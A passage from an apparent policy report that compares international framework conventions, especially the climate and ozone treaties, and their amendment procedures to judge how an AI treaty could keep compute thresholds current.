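Laboratory experiments can provide the comparison group that the real world lacks. Shortly after the Paris conference, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) published *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations*. Their volunteers played in small groups for real money. Each could keep money or contribute it to a common good that benefited the whole group, so each had a reason to let the others pay.

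The game followed the order of the Paris Agreement. The players first chose a collective target, then each announced a pledge, and finally each decided how much to contribute. The pledges were not binding. In some groups, the players also reviewed one another's behaviour.

Players who faced a review set higher collective targets and made larger pledges than players who did not, but they contributed little or no more money. If governments behaved the same way, the Paris Agreement would produce more ambitious plans but not lower emissions.

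A student in a laboratory game can make a pledge and drop it within an hour, whereas a government sets up ministries, passes laws and faces voters and courts that may hold it to its promise. Public criticism may add to this pressure. In the survey experiments reported in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance with International Agreements* (Tingley and Tomz, 2022), criticism of a country for falling short of its Paris commitments increased public support for meeting them. But a person gives up nothing by stating an opinion in a survey, much like a student making a pledge in the laboratory.

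The actual record lies between the two. UNEP's projections of warming under current policies have fallen by more than a degree since the Paris Agreement, so governments have done more than announce targets. Yet UNEP's 2025 report also found an "implementation gap" of 5 billion tonnes between the emissions that policies would produce in 2030 and those implied by the unconditional NDCs. The experiment is more worrying for AI, because anyone can compare a country's emissions with its pledge, but outsiders may not be able to tell whether a developer ran the safety tests its government had promised.

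### Why emissions did not fall

In *Three Decades of Climate Mitigation* (2021), Stoddard, Anderson and 21 other researchers, including Depledge, examined nine possible reasons why annual carbon dioxide emissions had risen by 60 per cent since 1990 despite all the negotiations and research. International negotiations were only one of the nine. The others included the fossil fuel industry, geopolitics and military interests, mainstream economics, energy systems, inequality and the lifestyles of rich people.

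Their common explanation is that the people and organisations that benefited most from fossil fuels also had great power over what governments considered realistic. Companies lobbied against limits. Computer models that assumed large carbon removals later in the century made delaying cuts seem affordable. Governments preferred measures that left economic growth and existing industries largely undisturbed, and the treaties reflected those preferences.

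If this is right, a better voting rule or a stricter protocol would have helped only a little, because the same interests would have worked to weaken it. The review covers a wide range of research but does not test how much each cause mattered. Power is also such a broad explanation that it could account for almost any failure. It explains less well why emissions fell in the EU, which had powerful energy companies and rich consumers too.

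Radoslav Dimitrov, a political scientist who has taken part in climate negotiations, argues in *Empty Institutions in Global Environmental Politics* (2020) that governments sometimes create international bodies that are designed to be ineffective. These empty institutions let governments hide failed negotiations. They can also act as decoys, because citizens who see regular meetings and declarations assume that someone is dealing with the problem and stop demanding action.

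Dimitrov's examples are the UN Forum on Forests, the UN Commission on Sustainable Development and the Copenhagen Accord. Critics who apply the label to the whole climate regime go further than he does. In *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change* (2016), he described the agreement as a political success and argued that negotiations had changed governments' minds by persuading them that climate action could benefit their economies.

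Governments' behaviour also suggests that the climate treaties are not empty. Oil exporters have spent three decades defending the consensus rule and fighting over single phrases, which would be a waste of effort if the texts had no consequences. A follower of Dimitrov could answer that a treaty meant as a decoy also needs convincing wording, and that governments may fight over a text mainly for the audience at home. The stronger evidence is that many governments passed climate laws, and some of those laws reduced emissions.

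Defenders of the climate treaties judge them by how much they have lowered projected warming. UNEP calls the Paris Agreement "pivotal" in lowering it. Bill Hare, who heads the think tank Climate Analytics, said in e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* that the agreement "helped steer countries' policies and public expectations". On this view, the rise in emissions since 1990 is the wrong test, because emissions might have risen more without the treaties. Nobody can verify that directly, but even a small contribution to a one-degree reduction in projected warming would matter a great deal, since every tenth of a degree adds to the damage.

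The defence depends on climate damage building up gradually. UNEP estimates that five more years of emissions at the current level would raise peak warming by about 0.1°C, so a regime that takes decades to change governments' behaviour still prevents some harm. Slow progress would be worth much less against a risk that a single AI model could create suddenly. An AI convention would therefore need to produce some binding safeguards early, even if its institutions took as long as the climate regime's to influence national laws.

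## Why other framework conventions did better or worse than climate

The ozone treaties have the same two-stage structure as the climate treaties, and their parties have almost stopped making the chemicals that destroy ozone. Other framework conventions have produced protocols that came late or don't address the main problem. The results depended mostly on how much the leading countries wanted binding rules and on what a country lost by staying out.

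### The ozone treaties

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would rise into the ozone layer, break apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries took similar steps.

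When treaty talks began in 1982, each side proposed what it had already done at home. The North American and Nordic governments wanted everyone to restrict CFC sprays. The European Community wanted a cap on factory capacity, which would have cost its producers little because they had capacity to spare. Neither side gave way, so the Vienna Convention of March 1985 contained no limits on any chemical. Its parties promised to cooperate on research, share information and take "appropriate measures" to protect the ozone layer. In a separate resolution, delegates asked UNEP to continue the talks and to call a conference on a protocol, if possible in 1987.

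Governments met that date. The Montreal Protocol, which they adopted on 16 September 1987, required developed countries to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by 1999. It also froze consumption of halons, a group of chemicals in fire extinguishers. Developing countries that used little of these substances had ten extra years. The protocol works out consumption from production and trade figures, so no government has to count refrigerators:

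consumption = production + imports − exports

Halving CFC consumption would not have saved the ozone layer, because the main CFCs stay in the air for 50 to 100 years and would have continued to build up. In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to end consumption in developed countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. The deadline for developing countries was 2010. The parties could act quickly partly because the protocol lets them tighten existing limits without a new round of ratification.

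By November 2026 the parties had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which serves both ozone treaties. The ozone layer itself is recovering much more slowly because gases released earlier are still in the air. Since about 2000, their concentration above the Antarctic has fallen roughly a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared.

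The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and UNEP sponsor a scientific assessment every four years, and the full text of the next is due at the end of 2026. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports newer research that puts full recovery up to a decade later, in the 2070s, because of space debris and rising emissions from feedstocks. Feedstocks are chemicals that factories turn into other products, and the protocol exempts them because negotiators assumed that almost none would escape.

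The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to whether the ozone layer is recovering. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, because an unusually strong ring of winds around the Antarctic trapped cold air in which ozone breaks down. NOAA (2026), the US agency for the oceans and the atmosphere, reports that the 2026 hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

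Weather varies so much that researchers needed a statistical test to show that the protocol was behind the ozone recovery. In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) used climate models to predict the pattern of recovery that falling chlorine levels should produce, by month and altitude. Satellite measurements since 2005 closely match that pattern, and natural variation is unlikely to explain the match.

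The treaty also led many companies to replace CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. To correct this, the parties agreed in the 2016 Kigali Amendment to cut HFCs, and 164 of them had ratified it by September 2025. Almost all parties have met their first targets, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). WMO expects the amendment to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, which makes it one of the more effective climate measures, although it is part of an ozone treaty.

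### Why the ozone protocol worked

Researchers and diplomats have offered at least six explanations for the protocol's success. They are easier to judge in chronological order, because some of the causes appeared only after governments adopted the protocol.

A few chemical companies, mostly in the United States and western Europe, made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. A deal between Washington and Brussels therefore covered most of the problem, whereas greenhouse gases come from nearly every farm, factory and vehicle. But concentration helps only if the few countries involved want an agreement. European producers had resisted limits for a decade, and a small number of military powers have similarly held up rules on autonomous weapons. Frontier AI is at least as concentrated as CFC production was, so a deal would need few signatures, but any one of the main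 countries could prevent it.

In 1987 cheap substitutes for CFCs existed only for some uses, although they are often given as the main reason for the protocol's success. Spray cans could use other gases. For refrigerators and car air conditioners, companies knew of promising chemicals but did not sell them, because they cost more than CFCs and no customer had a reason to pay extra. DuPont had shelved its research in the early 1980s, but in 1986 it said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The protocol created that market, and electronics makers soon found that they could clean many circuit boards without CFCs. So substitutes were partly a result of the protocol, although negotiators would hardly have agreed to halve consumption if companies had seen no way to do it.

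In AI, a substitute would be a safer way to get the same benefits, such as a model that does the same scientific work but will not help design weapons. A treaty could create demand for such models. It would appeal less to a government that wants the dangerous capability itself.

Public alarm at the Antarctic ozone hole explains less about the 1987 Montreal Protocol than people tend to assume. British scientists reported the hole in May 1985, two months after governments had adopted the Vienna Convention. At Montreal, negotiators left the hole out of their discussions because scientists had not yet proved what caused it. Research aircraft were collecting the decisive measurements over the Antarctic that month, and the first results came out about two weeks after the conference. The discovery must still have made governments more willing to act on a risk they had known about for years. It had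 a clearer effect on decisions after Montreal. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was also thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. DuPont announced within days that it would stop making CFCs, and two years later the parties agreed to phase them out completely.

The United States also expected to gain far more from the protocol than it would pay. The Environmental Protection Agency put the cost to the country at about $21 billion and the benefits at more than $3 trillion, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer. It expected benefits of more than $1 trillion even if no other country acted. The benefit estimates depend on the value the agency put on lives saved far into the next century, but they exceed the cost by so much that much more cautious assumptions would not have reversed the result. American companies expected restrictions at home and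 preferred rules that bound their European competitors too. The Senate approved the protocol by 83 votes to 0 in March 1988, but in 1997 it voted unanimously against the kind of treaty that became Kyoto.

Self-interest on this scale explains American leadership, and it suggests that rich countries might have made some of the cuts without a treaty. It does not explain why China or India would join, since both expected millions of households to buy their first refrigerator, and skin cancer is less common among people with darker skin. A government considering limits on frontier AI would also have to weigh the loss of military advantage, which limits on refrigerants did not threaten.

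### Trade limits and the Multilateral Fund

To bring in reluctant countries, the protocol made staying out costly through trade, and from 1990 its parties also paid developing countries to comply.

Under Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties within a year of the protocol's entry into force. The ban later extended to products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. The protocol also discouraged sales to non-parties through the way it calculated consumption. A country that made 100 tonnes of CFCs, imported none and exported 30 had a consumption of 70 tonnes. From 1993, it would no longer be able to subtract exports to non-parties, so if the 30 tonnes went to a non-party, its consumption would count as 100 tonnes and it would have to cut more at home. In 1990 the parties replaced this penalty with a complete ban on such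 exports. A non-party that already obeyed the protocol's limits could ask for an exemption, so the rules penalized countries more for exceeding the limits than for not joining.

Each new member made these trade limits more powerful by shrinking the market open to non-parties. The limits also kept factories from moving to countries that did not restrict the chemicals, which would have been the equivalent of carbon leakage. South Korea, which depended on exports of cars and appliances, joined in 1992, and accounts of its decision usually point to the trade limits. Their effect is hard to measure more exactly because the threat worked best when nobody had to carry it out. China and India were less exposed because they had large domestic markets, so the trade limits alone might not have persuaded them to join.

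Developing countries asked for money. In London in 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals. The United States had opposed such a fund until a few weeks before the meeting. Donors offered $160 million for the first three years, plus $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

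Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the fund's Executive Committee, as they later did on the board of the Green Climate Fund. UNEP, UNDP, the World Bank and the UN's industrial development organisation carry out the projects, as WMO's *Expanding the Watch* describes. Much of the work is converting particular factories, so donors can check what they paid for. The fund has also been cheap. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $360 million of new money. That is about $230 million a year, less than a thousandth of the annual climate finance that governments promised for 2035.

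American self-interest and the small number of producers are better explanations than the fund for why governments adopted the protocol in 1987, because the fund did not exist yet. The trade limits and the fund explain how an agreement among 24 countries and the European Community later became one that every country has ratified. An AI protocol could likewise begin with a few states and attract others later, for instance by offering access to advanced chips.

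The parties still disagree despite this success. At the same meeting in 2026, they could not agree on how to set up more atmospheric monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade. Measurements also show more HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, in the air than governments' reports can account for. These disputes do less damage than they would in the climate regime because the main limits are already in force.

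### Air pollution: rules that became more precise

The 1979 air pollution convention shows that a second stage can work without trade limits or large payments. A 1984 protocol only shared the cost of the joint monitoring programme. The parties then agreed to a uniform sulphur cut in 1985, protocols on nitrogen oxides in 1988 and on volatile organic compounds, which help form smog, in 1991, and national sulphur ceilings in 1994. Two more protocols followed in 1998, on heavy metals and on toxic chemicals that break down slowly. The Gothenburg Protocol of 1999 set national ceilings for four pollutants together, because they interact in the air and often come from the same sources.

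Negotiators could not have written the Gothenburg ceilings in 1979. They needed two decades of measurements and a computer model that estimated the cost of any set of national cuts and the damage that would remain. With the model, governments could look for the cheapest combination of cuts that gave the required protection, and each could examine the figures behind its own ceiling.

European sulphur emissions fell by roughly three-quarters between 1980 and 2010, but the protocols caused only part of the decline. Power stations also switched from coal to gas, heavy industry collapsed in the formerly communist countries, and European Community law limited emissions from power stations. Many of the governments that signed the 1985 protocol had already planned cuts as large as it required, and Britain, Poland and the United States did not join.

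Shared science had its clearest effect on West Germany, which opposed strict controls until the early 1980s, when its scientists reported widespread damage to German forests. The government then became one of the strongest supporters of cuts. Pollution harmed the countries that produced it as well as their neighbours, so better evidence could change what a government wanted. Evidence about AI would have a similar effect if it persuaded leading countries' governments that their own developers' models endangered their own citizens. Evidence of danger to other countries would influence them less.

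### Tobacco: detailed duties in the first treaty

The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, adopted in 2003, contains much more in its main text than the climate or ozone conventions do. Health warnings must cover at least 30 per cent of the main surfaces of a cigarette packet, and should cover half or more. Once the treaty took effect for a party, it had three years to introduce the warnings and five years to ban tobacco advertising as far as its constitution allowed. The treaty is close to what Villalobos and Maas call a hybrid convention.

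The convention already contained so much that the nine-year wait for a protocol mattered less. The parties adopted one against illicit trade in tobacco in 2012, and it entered into force in 2018. They have otherwise relied on guidelines, which the COP adopts without ratification and which are not formally binding.

Specific duties also helped governments defend their laws. When the tobacco company Philip Morris brought an international claim against Uruguay over its large warnings on cigarette packets and other restrictions, Uruguay relied on the convention and won in 2016. *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* calls the treaty "of paramount importance" to that defence. The paper also warns governments seeking similar treaties on other health risks that negotiations are expensive, may fail, and bring benefits only after many years.

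Smoking rates have fallen in most regions since 2003, but they were already falling in many rich countries. In 2019, Hoffman, Poirier and three colleagues found no significant change in the trend of global cigarette consumption after governments adopted the tobacco convention. Consumption fell faster than expected in rich countries but rose above expectations in poorer ones, where tobacco companies were expanding.

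Free-riding is a smaller problem for tobacco than for climate or ozone. A country that reduces smoking has healthier citizens whatever its neighbours do, so governments could accept specific duties in the tobacco convention without worrying much about who else joined. Some AI rules are similar, such as a duty to tell people when they are talking to a machine, and negotiators could put those in the first treaty. Limits on frontier models are harder because a government that accepts them has to care what its rivals do.

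### Biodiversity: protocols on side issues

Governments adopted the Convention on Biological Diversity in May 1992, the same month as the climate convention. It aims to conserve species and habitats, make their use sustainable, and fairly share the profits from genetic resources, such as a plant that yields a drug. Its first protocol came eight years later, after talks in Cartagena, Colombia, collapsed in 1999 because six countries exporting farm products objected. The Cartagena Protocol lets a country decide, before the first shipment, whether to admit living genetically modified organisms, such as seeds. The Nagoya Protocol of 2010 covers the sharing of profits from genetic resources.

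A bigger problem than delay was that neither protocol limits the clearing of forests, overfishing or the other main causes of species loss. The parties have adopted only non-binding targets on these, through COP decisions. They set twenty for 2020, and the convention's secretariat found that the world had fully met none of them. They adopted another set in 2022.

The protocols covered subjects where an organised group of countries had something definite to gain, such as control over imports or a share of profits. No comparable group could win binding limits on land use, which would have affected farming and property in every country. An AI convention might develop the same way, with early protocols on sharing computing power or labelling AI content, and none on the most dangerous models.

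### Conventional weapons: thirteen years without a protocol

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. Its main text is mostly procedural, and the restrictions are in protocols. Governments adopted the first three protocols with the convention, and a state must accept at least two to join, so the restrictions did not have to wait for a second stage of negotiation.

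In 1995 the convention's parties also adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently, before such weapons came into wide use. Armies gave up little, because the protocol still let them use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. Where major powers valued a weapon more, the consensus rule prevented a full ban. Governments that wanted to outlaw anti-personnel mines and cluster bombs made separate treaties in 1997 and 2008, which the United States, Russia and China have not joined.

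In 2013 the parties decided to begin discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator. They had still not begun to negotiate a protocol when they met for a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a statement by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for such a treaty. But Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reports that the 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate one. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia.

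The parties agreed only that experts should draft rules until 2028. The experts will also recommend whether the rules should be binding, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). If all goes well, governments could open treaty negotiations 15 years after they first took up the subject, and armed forces will have had those years to buy autonomous weapons and come to depend on them.

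This is the most discouraging precedent for an AI convention, since it concerns the same technology and some of the same governments. The parties had a standing forum, regular meetings and a parent treaty designed to have protocols added, but none of this helped while two military powers preferred no binding rules and could block a decision.

### The effects of treaties in general

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) compared treaties across many fields in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. Over ten years, the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, Hoffman writes on the Democracy Without Borders website. They found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects and combined the results of the 82 better studies.

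According to Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what governments had intended, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian law, shipping and security mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms, which penalize parties that break the rules, were the only design choice that seemed able to make treaties in these other fields more effective, so Poirier and Hoffman recommend that policymakers use them.

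Trade treaties have an enforcement advantage that other treaties can only partly copy. If one country raises a tariff unlawfully, the country it harms can raise its own in return, which puts little burden on the enforcer and serves its interest. But a government cannot sensibly respond to a neighbour's pollution by polluting more. The Montreal Protocol solved this problem by attaching trade limits to an environmental rule, and the review's findings make it more plausible that those limits mattered.

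The review's evidence is especially limited for the ozone case because, as with the Paris Agreement, nearly every country has joined and researchers have no comparison group. Studies that compare members with non-members also miss benefits that reach both, such as cheaper substitutes. The finding on enforcement is less certain than the main result, because few treaties outside trade and finance have strong enforcement and governments may accept it only where they already intend to comply. Adding penalties to an AI treaty could improve compliance among its members, but it could also lead the countries that matter most to stay out.

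### The cases compared

The table counts years from the adoption of each convention to the adoption of its first protocol. The speed of the first protocol is a poor predictor of results, since the weapons convention had protocols from the first day and Kyoto followed its parent treaty as quickly as the first air pollution protocol. Only the ozone treaties had a serious penalty for staying out. The air pollution convention did fairly well without one because polluters were harming themselves. Six cases are too few to separate these causes, especially since the ozone treaties had nearly all the advantages at once.

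| Convention | Years to first protocol | Key actors | Substitutes | Penalty for staying out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution (1979) | 5 (6 to the first required cuts) | About 30 governments in Europe and North America | Cleaner fuels and filters, at a cost | None | Large cuts, partly for other reasons |
| Conventional weapons (1980) | 0 | A few military powers | Good for blinding lasers, disputed for autonomous weapons | None | Some bans, but no protocol on autonomous weapons |
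| Ozone (1985) | 2 | A few chemical companies and their governments | Partial in 1987, good soon afterwards | Trade limits | 99.5 per cent phased out, ozone layer recovering |
| Biodiversity (1992) | 8 | Nearly every country | Few for land and fisheries | None | Protocols on side issues, targets for 2020 missed |
| Climate (1992) | 5 | Around 20 large emitters and most industries | Expensive at first, now cheap for electricity | None | Emissions up, projected warming down |
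| Tobacco (2003) | 9 | A few large companies and nearly every health ministry | Not needed, since the aim is for people to quit | None | Many national laws, uncertain effect on global consumption |

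## How treaty rules are updated, and whether they can keep pace with AI

Parties can change a treaty's rules in several ways, some taking years and others only months. Most of the faster ways skip ratification, so a state may take on duties that its parliament never voted for. This trade-off between speed and parliamentary approval is harder for AI than for climate, because the computing power needed for a given capability can fall severalfold while governments are still ratifying a change.

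### Eight ways to change a rule

The table lists the main procedures, roughly from slowest to fastest. The times run from the day the parties adopt a change to the day it takes effect, so they leave out the negotiations.

| Procedure | Who decides | Whom it binds | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| New protocol | Parties to the convention, usually by consensus | States that ratify it | 1.3 years (Montreal) to 7.2 years (Kyoto) |
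| Amendment | Parties, by consensus or a large majority | Parties that ratify it | 2.2 years (Kigali) to 8.1 years (Doha) |
| Tacit acceptance (shipping safety) | Governments in a technical committee, by two-thirds | All parties except those that object | 18 to 24 months |
| Ozone adjustment | Parties, by two-thirds, with majorities of both developed and developing countries | Every party already subject to the rule | 8 to 10 months |
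| Annex change with a right to opt out (climate convention) | Parties, by three-quarters | All parties except those that object | 6 months after official notice |
| COP decision | Parties, usually by consensus | Usually nobody, unless the treaty gives it legal force | At once |
| Technical standard | An expert body | Nobody, unless a treaty or national law refers to it | On publication, though drafting can take years |
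| Provisional application | Each state for itself | That state | As early as the day of signature |

Protocols and amendments are slow largely because a government that does nothing counts as not having agreed. For example, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) covers matters such as lifeboats and fire protection, and governments adopted six sets of amendments to its 1960 version between 1966 and 1973. Each set needed acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, but none received it, according to *Conventions*, an overview by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. In 1974 governments put all the changes into a new treaty instead.

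Under the 1974 Safety of Life at Sea convention, parties that do not object to a change are treated as accepting it, a procedure known as tacit acceptance. Changes to most of the technical annexes go through unless more than a third of the parties object, or the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Parties normally have two years to object, but the Maritime Safety Committee can shorten this to one. The change takes effect six months after that period ends, according to the amendment clause reproduced in the legal database i-law. A party that objects does not have to follow the new rule. Changes to the main articles still bind only the parties that accept them.

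The climate convention's rule for annexes also treats silence as agreement, but the waiting period is shorter and a minority cannot block a change for everyone. Other treaties use annexes for much more important rules than the climate convention's lists and forms. One annex to the 1972 London Convention on dumping at sea is a "black list" of wastes that ships may not dump. A two-thirds majority can change it, according to the UNFCCC secretariat's 1996 survey.

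Technical standards can acquire legal weight when a treaty refers to them. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, an international body, writes food safety standards that are not binding by themselves. But under World Trade Organization rules, a country that follows them is presumed to comply with its trade duties on food safety, so a new standard has legal consequences without any change to the treaty.

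States can also agree to apply a treaty provisionally, before it enters into force. Governments applied the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. A state can usually end provisional application by giving notice, and some constitutions require parliament's approval before it can begin. Provisional application therefore works best for duties that governments can already carry out under existing law.

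### One ozone adjustment from start to finish

The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol wanted a text they could adapt quickly to new scientific evidence, according to the WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol*. They therefore let the parties change existing limits by "adjustment", which needs no ratification. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. The 2007 adjustment concerned hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which companies had adopted as a stopgap because they damage ozone less than CFCs do.

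An adjustment starts with an assessment. Article 6 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) requires the parties to review their control measures at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. One panel covers the science of the ozone layer, another the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and a third the available technology and its cost. In its 2006 report, the science panel listed one of the HCFCs among the main contributors to ozone depletion at the time, and the technology panel recommended a faster phase-out that year.

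Governments then made proposals. The secretariat must send these to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider them. The United States submitted its proposal on 14 March 2007, six months and three days before the meeting opened in Montreal. According to the State Department, EPA and NOAA's *Montreal Protocol Amendments*, the proposal would have ended HCFC use ten years earlier than planned, added intermediate cuts, set an earlier baseline and dealt with the most damaging HCFCs first. IISD's *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007) records five other proposals, including a joint one from Argentina and Brazil.

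Delegates bargained for most of the week, mainly in a small closed group. They argued about money and the baseline from which developing countries would measure their cuts. A later baseline would be more generous because HCFC use in those countries was still growing. The United States suggested 2008–2009, while many developing countries wanted 2009–2010 or later. Brazil and Argentina wanted a legal link between the cuts and the funding. On Friday evening the parties agreed to the later baseline in exchange for larger cuts, and promised that the Multilateral Fund would cover developing countries' extra costs.

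The new schedule, set out in UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 2007 in Montreal* (2007), required developed countries to cut HCFC use by 75 per cent by 2010, 90 per cent by 2015 and nearly 100 per cent by 2020. Developing countries had to freeze their use in 2013 and end nearly all of it by 2030. Both final dates were ten years earlier than before.

If delegates had not reached consensus, they could have voted, and the table shows the majorities required. The parties have never needed to use this rule, but a government that knows it can lose a vote has more reason to compromise than one with a veto.

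Adjustments take effect six months after the UN sends official notice of them, unless the parties decide otherwise. Sending the notice can take a few months. Parties adopted the first *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) in June 1990, and they took effect nine months later, in March 1991. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) shows a gap of eight months, and the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* shows a gap of ten months for the adjustments of November 1992. The industry group EFCTC expected the 2007 changes to apply before June 2008, about 14 months after the American proposal.

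### New substances need an amendment

An adjustment can change how much of a listed substance countries may make or use, and by when, but it cannot add a substance to the list. The parties had to add HCFCs by amendment in 1992 before they could adjust the limits on them in 2007. By then 178 parties had ratified that amendment, and the new schedule applied to them without another vote in any parliament. Only 132 parties had ratified a 1999 amendment that added another chemical, even after eight years.

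Limits on HFCs also needed an amendment. The parties adopted it in Kigali in October 2016, and it took effect in January 2019, but dozens had still not ratified it in 2025.

The fast procedure therefore works better when a known problem grows than when a new kind of problem appears, and AI is likely to produce both. The parties to a treaty that limited training compute could adjust the limit quickly, but they might need an amendment to cover a danger that does not depend on training compute, such as large numbers of small models working together. Negotiators could reduce this problem by regulating broad categories, for example any model with a capability on an agreed list, and letting the parties add capabilities by a qualified vote, a power the ozone negotiators did not include in their adjustment procedure.

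### How long treaties take to enter into force

The Montreal Protocol entered into force 1.3 years after its adoption, the Kyoto Protocol after 7.2 years and the Paris Agreement after 0.9 years. These differences reflect politics and drafting more than any inherent speed of treaty-making. The Montreal Protocol set 1 January 1989 as its starting date, provided that 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled had ratified by then. The Kyoto Protocol had to wait for Russia to ratify after the United States refused to join. The Paris Agreement contained few new duties that needed a parliament's approval.

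The Paris Agreement looks much less quick when its negotiations are counted. Governments launched them in Durban in December 2011, and the agreement entered into force 4.9 years later. The Kyoto Protocol took 9.9 years to enter into force, counted from the Berlin Mandate that launched its negotiations.

Larger groups generally take longer to agree. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26 per cent, while a round that began in 1986 took 125 parties 91 months to agree on 38 per cent. The comparison is rough, since the later round also covered many other subjects. In AI, a few states have much more at stake than the rest, and companies know far more than governments. According to the paper, either condition makes rule-making for new technologies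 especially slow.

### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

Many proposals for regulating AI apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, but developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale of capability, and estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

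Suppose that governments adopt a threshold because models trained with that much compute have a dangerous capability. By the time the treaty enters into force, the threshold is too high by this factor:

factor = (yearly efficiency gain) ^ (years from adoption to entry into force)

If the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and the delay is as long as the Montreal Protocol's, the number of operations needed to reach the dangerous capability falls by a factor of 6^1.3, or about 10. A developer could then reach it with 10²⁵ operations. The factor is about 5 with the Paris Agreement's delay and about 390,000 with Kyoto's.

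The next table applies the same calculation to other procedures. Its last column uses a slower rate from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which reports that better algorithms cut the price of running models of a given ability by a factor of 3.2 a year. This rate is for running models rather than training them, so the column is only a more cautious comparison.

| Case | Delay in years | Factor at sixfold a year | Factor at 3.2-fold a year |
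|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol | 7.2 | 390,000 | 4,400 |
| Kigali Amendment | 2.2 | 53 | 13 |
| Shipping safety amendment | 1.5 to 2 | 15 to 36 | 6 to 10 |
| Montreal Protocol | 1.3 | 10 | 4.5 |
| Paris Agreement | 0.9 | 5 | 2.9 |
| Ozone adjustments of 1990 | 0.7 | 3.4 | 2.2 |

The figure of 390,000 is not a forecast. It would mean that a capability that once took 10²⁶ operations to train now takes about 2.6 × 10²⁰, which a single modern AI chip could perform in about a week. This is doubtful partly because a small error in the yearly rate becomes a very large one over seven years. The 3.2-fold estimate has a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8. Compounded over Kyoto's delay, those bounds give factors of about 22 and 900,000.

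Efficiency gains also depend on the size of the training run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that efficiency improved 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold of this was independent of scale. The rest came from techniques that help large training runs much more than small ones. A developer with one chip would therefore miss most of the benefit, and the calculation becomes less reliable the further it goes below the original threshold. Governments would probably also revise a number that had become useless rather than wait seven years for it to take effect.

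The shorter delays are more worrying because estimating their effects requires less extrapolation. Even an ozone adjustment, the quickest binding procedure in the table, would leave the threshold too high by a factor of two to three. The protocol requires six months before the meeting and another six after the notice, so an adjustment takes at least a year. If an AI treaty shortened each period to six weeks, the threshold would still be too high by a factor of about 1.5 at the sixfold rate.

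Figures from one developer suggest that a fixed compute threshold can already miss leading models. An American executive order of 2023 and a Californian law of 2025 both used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Even so, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the models his company, Anthropic, released in 2026 fell below the threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. A treaty adopted in 2023 with the same threshold would not have covered them.

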